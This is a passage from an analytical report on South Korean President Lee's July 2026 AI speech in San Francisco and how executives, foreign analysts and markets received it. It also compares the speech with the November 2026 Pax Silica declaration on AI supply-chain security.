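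These groups had several reasons to be interested. Lee made no promises about working conditions in chip plants or the water and electricity that the plants and data centres would use. The longer hours that The Korea Times supported in an editorial would affect researchers directly. Digital-rights groups could have asked who would control the data from the factories and cities that Lee offered as a test bed.

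The health of chip workers is an older concern. On 24 July, hours before the speech, Pressian reported in a headline that chemicals were still killing workers in the shadow of a semiconductor power. The article was not a response to Lee, but he was celebrating the same industry, and his audience had no reason to bring up its record on worker safety.

Minbyun and other human rights groups had criticised the AI Framework Act in January, before Lee presented it in San Francisco as something to share with the world.

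### What did the American executives say?

The executives spoke warmly of South Korea, and all of them were either doing business with the Korean companies present or hoping to.

| Executive | Reported view | Business with the Korean companies |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | South Korea is in an "AI golden age" | Buys memory from them and sells them processors |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Anthropic has signed supply deals with Samsung and SK Hynix | Buys memory and may use an SK Telecom data centre |
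| Hock Tan, Broadcom | Broadcom will probably need more memory than is available | Plans to buy memory and manufacturing from Samsung |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI wants SK to supply it with chips directly | Seeks memory from SK |

Huang's phrase comes from a Pressian headline, which also reported Lee's reply that the country was only now at the threshold of that age. Amodei gave his views at the summit himself. Chey, the SK chairman, relayed Tan's and Altman's views by describing his conversations with them to the audience.

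Chey was selling memory to these companies, so his account is not independent evidence of what they thought of Lee's plans.

Chey also caused some confusion about Anthropic by saying that the company was making its own "computing power" and regularly checked how many chips would be available. Cherney and Yang thought he might be referring to Anthropic's plan to design its own chips, which Reuters had reported earlier. An Anthropic spokesperson said there was nothing new to announce, and Amodei did not comment on the plan.

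A chip designed by Anthropic would probably be good news for South Korea. It would compete with Nvidia's processors but very likely need the same kind of memory. Samsung might also hope to manufacture it.

Nvidia emphasised its own role in *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future With NVIDIA and Partners*. There were good grounds both for its description of South Korea's future as dependent on Nvidia and for Lee's description of a supply chain that depends on South Korea.

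The remarks reported from the stage were about supply, computing power and investment. Cherney and Yang quoted no executive on the Global AI Hub, sharing AI's gains or AI safety. Amodei and Altman both speak often about the risks of AI and could have discussed Lee's fourth pledge, but they had come to a business event and Lee had given them little to respond to.

### How did analysts abroad read it?

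Foreign analysts paid more attention to diplomacy than to the text of the Declaration. Chanlett-Avery and Lee thought South Korea could act as a bridge between the major powers and the middle powers (influential countries that are less powerful than the United States or China), and between rich and poorer countries.

They had several reasons. AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, which pressures other countries to choose a side. South Korea has long worked with Washington on security while trading heavily with China. It also has good relations with Japan, India and Australia, and it was once poor itself. Its chips and AI industry give it something other countries want.

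Chanlett-Avery and Lee linked this to South Korea's wish to join the G7, the group of seven large democratic economies, which has often invited it as a guest. They thought South Korea was a strong candidate but would have to look beyond the Korean peninsula, accept more obligations and keep up its partnership with Japan.

South Korea's ambition to be a bridge to developing countries is plausible, but memory chips may not be enough to achieve it. Large American companies have long-term contracts for much of the supply, and these countries can't outbid them in a shortage. South Korea would have to offer developing countries something else, such as training, AI services or computing time. The Global AI Hub might eventually provide these, but it was still a very small project in 2026.

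박기범 reported a different interpretation from Korean industry, in which the United States gains a way to hold back China by tying South Korean manufacturing into an American-centred AI system. In this interpretation, the summit might also signal a reorganisation of global supply chains.

The two interpretations are partly compatible. South Korea could work closely with American companies and still help Brazil or India adopt AI. But the more its industry becomes part of a system designed to contain China, the harder it will be for other middle powers to see South Korea as neutral. Korean chipmakers also have factories in China, so a complete split with China would hurt them.

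Chanlett-Avery and Lee ended by asking whether thriving commercial partnerships could encourage the two allied governments to cooperate on technology while Trump's foreign policy was straining relations. The summit could not settle this, since company executives made the agreements in San Francisco.

### Did Washington or Beijing respond?

Neither government seems to have responded officially to the speech. Lee asked nothing of the Trump administration, and the Declaration had no text for another state to accept or reject. American officials were also dealing with South Korea on tariffs and export controls, where they had much more at stake than in a speech to executives.

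Beijing also had little reason to comment, because Lee's pledges, unlike some of the Korean commentary, did not present the supply chain as a weapon against China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticized the similarly named November declaration, not Lee's.

### What did share prices do?

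On Monday 27 July, the first Korean trading day after the speech, the KOSPI closed at 6,755.75, according to NewsTomato's *코스피·코스닥 급락에 동반 매도 사이드카* (2026). This was about 1 percent above the 6,691.22 that Shin's *KOSPI Falls Over 5% During Trading Session* (2026) reported for 1:51 p.m. on Friday.

Friday's fall in share prices cannot have been a reaction to the speech. At 11:23 a.m. in Seoul, Samsung and SK Hynix were both down about 6.5 percent and Hyundai Motor was down 8.8 percent. It was still Thursday evening in San Francisco, and Lee did not speak until the next day.

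As prices fell on Friday, private investors bought a net 4.2 trillion won of shares by early afternoon, while foreigners sold a net 2.7 trillion. Some buyers may have hoped for good news from San Francisco, but private investors had also bought during the drop on 16 July, when no summit was imminent.

Anyone who bought shares because of the summit soon saw the market fall. Financial News reported in *'Black Tuesday' KOSPI Falls More Than 9%, Retreats to the 6,100 Level* (2026) that the KOSPI fell by more than 9 percent on the morning of Tuesday 28 July. A circuit breaker stopped trading that day, and another did so on Wednesday. Park (2026) reported in *KOSPI Up 13%, KOSDAQ Up 7% in 'Sharp Rally'* that the index rose by 13 percent in early trading on Friday 31 July, with SK Hynix up by almost 23 percent. American chip stocks had recovered the night before.

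Money Today put the average daily volatility in July at 4.43 percent, compared with 1 percent in the previous year. A rise of 1 percent therefore doesn't stand out from an ordinary July day, and it is almost no evidence of how investors received the speech.

Calmer markets would not have solved the problem entirely, for two reasons:

- **Investors knew about the summit in advance.** Officials had told reporters on 22 July to expect company deals, perhaps with large figures. Some of the good news may already have been in the price by Friday.
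- **The speech and the deals arrived together.** Investors in Seoul learned of both over the same weekend. If Samsung's shares had soared on Monday, the likely reason would have been the Broadcom deal rather than Lee's pledges.

An economist could compare Samsung and SK Hynix with a foreign rival such as Micron to control for news that affected all memory makers. This would better estimate the effect of the whole summit, but it still could not separate the Declaration's effect from that of the deals.

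The falls on Tuesday and Wednesday were part of a decline that had started in June, so they don't show that investors disliked the speech either. A headline carried by Euronext also linked the $2 trillion rout to disappointing results from SK Hynix, which would matter far more to the company's shareholders than a list of national goals.

### Could approval polls show what voters thought?

Lee's approval rating is an even poorer guide to how the speech was received than share prices are. A typical Korean poll asks about 1,000 people whether the president is doing a good job, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4.4 points, so a rise from, say, 55 to 58 percent after the trip could easily be due to chance.

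Even a larger change would have had many possible causes. Within a week of the speech, the stock market crashed twice and partly recovered, and Lee began a state visit to Brazil. His office was discussing higher property taxes, and his party was pushing a disputed plan to reduce prosecutors' powers. Voters probably cared more about at least some of these than about the speech.

The crash's effect on Lee's ratings would be the hardest to separate from the trip's. Someone who lost their savings that week might have rated Lee badly even if they liked everything he said in San Francisco.

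Pollsters could get a better sense of public opinion by asking people whether they had heard of the Declaration and what they thought of each pledge, but many would probably judge it by whether they already supported Lee. A better poll would describe the pledges to two similar groups and mention his name to only one.

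## How does the speech differ from the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026?

Lee's speech has little in common with the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, apart from the city and an interest in AI supply chains. Lee spoke only for South Korea, whereas South Korea and nine other governments signed the November declaration, which was about keeping sensitive technology from hostile actors. The declaration was part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that South Korea had joined more than seven months before Lee's speech.

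### What is Pax Silica?

Pax Silica is a group of governments that cooperate to secure AI supply chains, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The US State Department runs it, and Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025.

South Korea was a founding member of Pax Silica. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025 with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the declaration as non-binding in its *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

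Ten more members, including Argentina, Chile, Germany and the European Union, joined at a second summit in June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts the new total at 24. Kim Jina, a South Korean vice foreign minister, attended the summit (IANS, *S. Korean Vice FM attends Pax Silica Summit*, 2026).

American officials have described Pax Silica in different ways. The State Department said it was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. But in a speech at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, Helberg presented it as part of a race that the United States had to win. He wanted to "ensure American-led systems are the global default".

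This second aim fits poorly with South Korea's policy of running AI for All mostly on Korean models. South Korea can help secure American supply chains and still prefer its own models, but it can't fully share Helberg's goal for the market.

Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States. They also find it odd that Canada and Mexico are missing.

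### What did the ten governments agree in November?

Kim Jina signed the November declaration for South Korea on 15 November 2026, at a Pax Silica retreat that Helberg convened in San Francisco. The State Department published it the same day. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarised the department's release in detail.

The governments agreed to protect two kinds of assets:

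- **Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, materials, components, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities. They count as sensitive if a hostile actor who stole or acquired them could gain a significant military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or could otherwise threaten national or economic security.
- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The governments want to prevent disruption, hostile control and leaks of the data passing through these systems.

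They also proposed five working groups, on policies that encourage innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chain cooperation, secure hubs for supply chains, and security and resilience. The State Department's release uses "Super Intelligence" where most news reports use "AI", but the definitions cover chips, ports and power networks that today's AI needs.

Lee's government had already accepted much of this in principle before he spoke in July. The founding declaration, in a copy from the Lithuanian government, supported cooperation on enforcing national policies to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The November text added shared definitions and a plan for the working groups.

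The November declaration does not by itself create tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) explained. Each government still has to decide what to do. South Korea, for example, could tighten its export rules or conclude that its existing rules are enough.

The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

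One project could eventually affect Korean exporters directly. The State Department wants to build a system that verifies cargo and speeds up customs for trusted shippers, starting in Panama. Tanner and colleagues report that the system could expand to other Pax Silica economies if the trial works. A Korean chipmaker might then get its goods through customs faster but have to share more of its shipping records.

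### Did Singapore sign?

The State Department lists ten countries: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Some early reports left Singapore out. The iNews24 article *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박정민, 2026) and Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* named only the other nine. Both relied on a Financial Times story based on what Helberg had told the newspaper. Neither article presented its list as complete, since the Korean list ends with 등 ("and others") and the Indian one introduces some of the names with "including".

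*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) has a State Department photograph whose caption also includes Singapore. News agencies reported ten signatories, which supports including Singapore too, because the shorter lists have only nine.

More governments may have signed since. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, wrote that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably sign within days, and Open Magazine added the European Commission to that list. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily still counted nine partners besides the United States, but it may have repeated the original number.

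### The two documents side by side

| | Lee's speech | The November declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 July 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| Author | Lee and his office | Ten governments, led by the United States |
| Legal status | One government's statement, with no signatories | A political commitment with signatories but no treaty obligations |
| Audience | Korean and American executives and investors | The governments that signed and, indirectly, China |
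| Aim | Attract investment and make South Korea irreplaceable | Protect technology and infrastructure from theft, disruption and hostile control |
| Treatment of other countries | Invites all of them into the AI market | Favours trusted partners and guards against unnamed hostile actors |

### How did Seoul and Washington explain the agreement?

South Korea's foreign ministry emphasised business in its account of Kim Jina's trip. She met Helberg on 16 November, the day after signing, and described South Korea's strengths across the AI industry and its readiness to work with the United States and other partners, according to The Korea Herald's *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* (2026). She also outlined major projects in semiconductors, data centres and physical AI, the same three areas as the June megaprojects. Helberg proposed more cooperation between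 the two countries' companies.

Kim Jina therefore used a trip about security to pursue the commercial aims of Lee's speech. She also asked the United States to help with Korean investments there and to let Korean businesspeople visit reliably. The second request came after American immigration officers detained more than 300 South Korean workers at a battery plant construction site in Georgia in September 2025.

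Helberg emphasised security. According to Open Magazine, he told the Financial Times that one country may have the expertise to design a chip, another the equipment to manufacture it and a third the port that ships it. He said no government can protect the whole supply chain alone, and called the partners' agreement to share responsibility for its security historic.

His example fits South Korea well. SK Hynix's HBM4 uses base chips from Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, and much of it ends up beside American processors. A theft or a blocked port in any of these places could hurt the others. But Helberg's argument supports cooperation with every country in the chain, including China, a major supplier of minerals and buyer of chips.

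The declaration does not name China, but Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reported that the governments had written it "with China in mind". They signed it four days before President Trump was due to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

### Can every nation take part if some technology is off limits?

In July Lee spoke of a global AI market "in which all nations can participate". This is compatible with the November declaration if participating means being able to use AI and build businesses with it. A hospital in Kenya can use a Korean diagnostic service without learning how SK Hynix stacks memory chips. Governments have long sold goods widely while restricting the knowledge of how to make them.

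South Korea also has its own reasons to protect technology. Its prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing memory technology to CXMT, a Chinese rival. Lee would want to stop such leaks even if the United States had never started Pax Silica.

Some of the countries Lee hopes to work with are also in Pax Silica. Chile and Argentina joined in June, about a month before he was due to visit them, and India signed the November declaration. But Brazil, where he made his state visit, was not among the ten members that joined in June.

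People in poorer countries may not welcome the projects even if their governments join. The Philippine government has agreed to host a large industrial hub under Pax Silica, and Maxwell reported that tens of thousands of people had protested against it. More than 70 organisations formed a network to oppose the initiative. Activists fear that the hub would strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Lee promised "horizontal partnerships" with developing countries, and the coalition's reputation could make that promise less convincing.

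Two other parts of Lee's speech are harder to reconcile with the declaration than the line about all nations.

Lee promised to help ensure that companies everywhere could build AI infrastructure "under any circumstances". South Korea can't keep that promise to a Chinese company that needs a chip South Korea has agreed to withhold.

Lee also wanted South Korea to be irreplaceable, while the November signatories agreed to reduce excessive dependencies by diversifying their suppliers. They were probably thinking mainly of Chinese minerals and components, but the world also depends heavily on Korean HBM. The United States or Japan could cite the declaration when asking SK Hynix to build more factories abroad. South Korea could reply that a trusted supplier is less dangerous than a hostile one, though trust wouldn't help if a war stopped Korean production.

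### What could change for Korean chips and factories in China?

China and Hong Kong bought about half of South Korea's chip exports in 2024. Many of these chips were ordinary memory for phones, computers and other electronics. Selling them is consistent with the declaration, since phone memory rarely gives a buyer a significant military advantage.

HBM is more sensitive because a buyer could use it in processors that run military AI. But the United States had already restricted HBM exports to China, including Korean-made HBM, in December 2024, a year before Pax Silica began. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore probably lost few sales because of the November declaration.

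Ordinary server memory is the difficult case. AI data centres need large amounts of it, so a strict government could argue that it strengthens China's AI industry and belongs on the sensitive list. South Korea could answer that a ban would lead Chinese companies to buy more from CXMT, giving CXMT the money to catch up. That is a good argument against a broad ban, but it weakens as CXMT's products improve anyway.

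The factories in China are a more immediate problem. Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and storage chips in Dalian. All three plants depend on American equipment. In 2025 the United States announced that it would end the standing permission that let the companies import this equipment without separate licences, then approved shipments for 2026 only. Yearly approvals make it hard to plan a factory that takes many years to pay for itself.

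The November definition of sensitive technology includes manufacturing capabilities. Read strictly, it would cover sending better machines to Wuxi, because they would give China an advanced production line that it might one day take over or copy. A looser reading would allow the shipments, since the plant remains a Korean company's property and supplies customers around the world. The US Commerce Department's reluctance in November to let equipment into Dalian suggests that American officials lean towards the strict reading.

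Much also depends on whom the governments consider hostile. South Korea can apply the term to thieves and smugglers without calling China an enemy, while the United States can apply it much more broadly. This vagueness probably made the declaration easier to sign, but the two governments will have to settle the disagreement whenever a shipment comes up. The working groups could give South Korea a place to argue for longer approvals and the United States another place to demand tighter controls.

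President Lee has tried to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. In 2026 he visited China and proposed closer cooperation with NATO on advanced technology, including AI, as Chanlett-Avery and Lee noted. This balance is hardest to keep in semiconductors, because memory chips can be both an export and a security concern.

### Is China's criticism fair?

Science and Technology Daily accused the ten governments of building an "exclusive small circle" and of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. It argued that AI depends on open-source work, hardware production divided among countries, and varied markets. In its view, excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and lose the signatories' companies customers.

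"Blockading" is an exaggeration, since the declaration bans no trade. The newspaper also left out China's own restrictions on rare earths, which are one reason other countries want new suppliers. China is also building its own international group. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

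The warning about lost customers is more persuasive, especially for South Korea. An American software company may sell little in China, but Samsung and SK Hynix have factories and customers there. The memory shortage makes this risk look smaller than it is, because other buyers would currently take almost any chip that China didn't. Losing Chinese orders would hurt much more in a downturn.

China could also retaliate. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile defence system in 2016, China cut group tourism to the country and pressured Lotte, the Korean conglomerate that had provided the land. China largely left memory chips alone because its electronics factories needed them. That dependence still gives South Korea some protection, but less as Chinese customers switch to CXMT.
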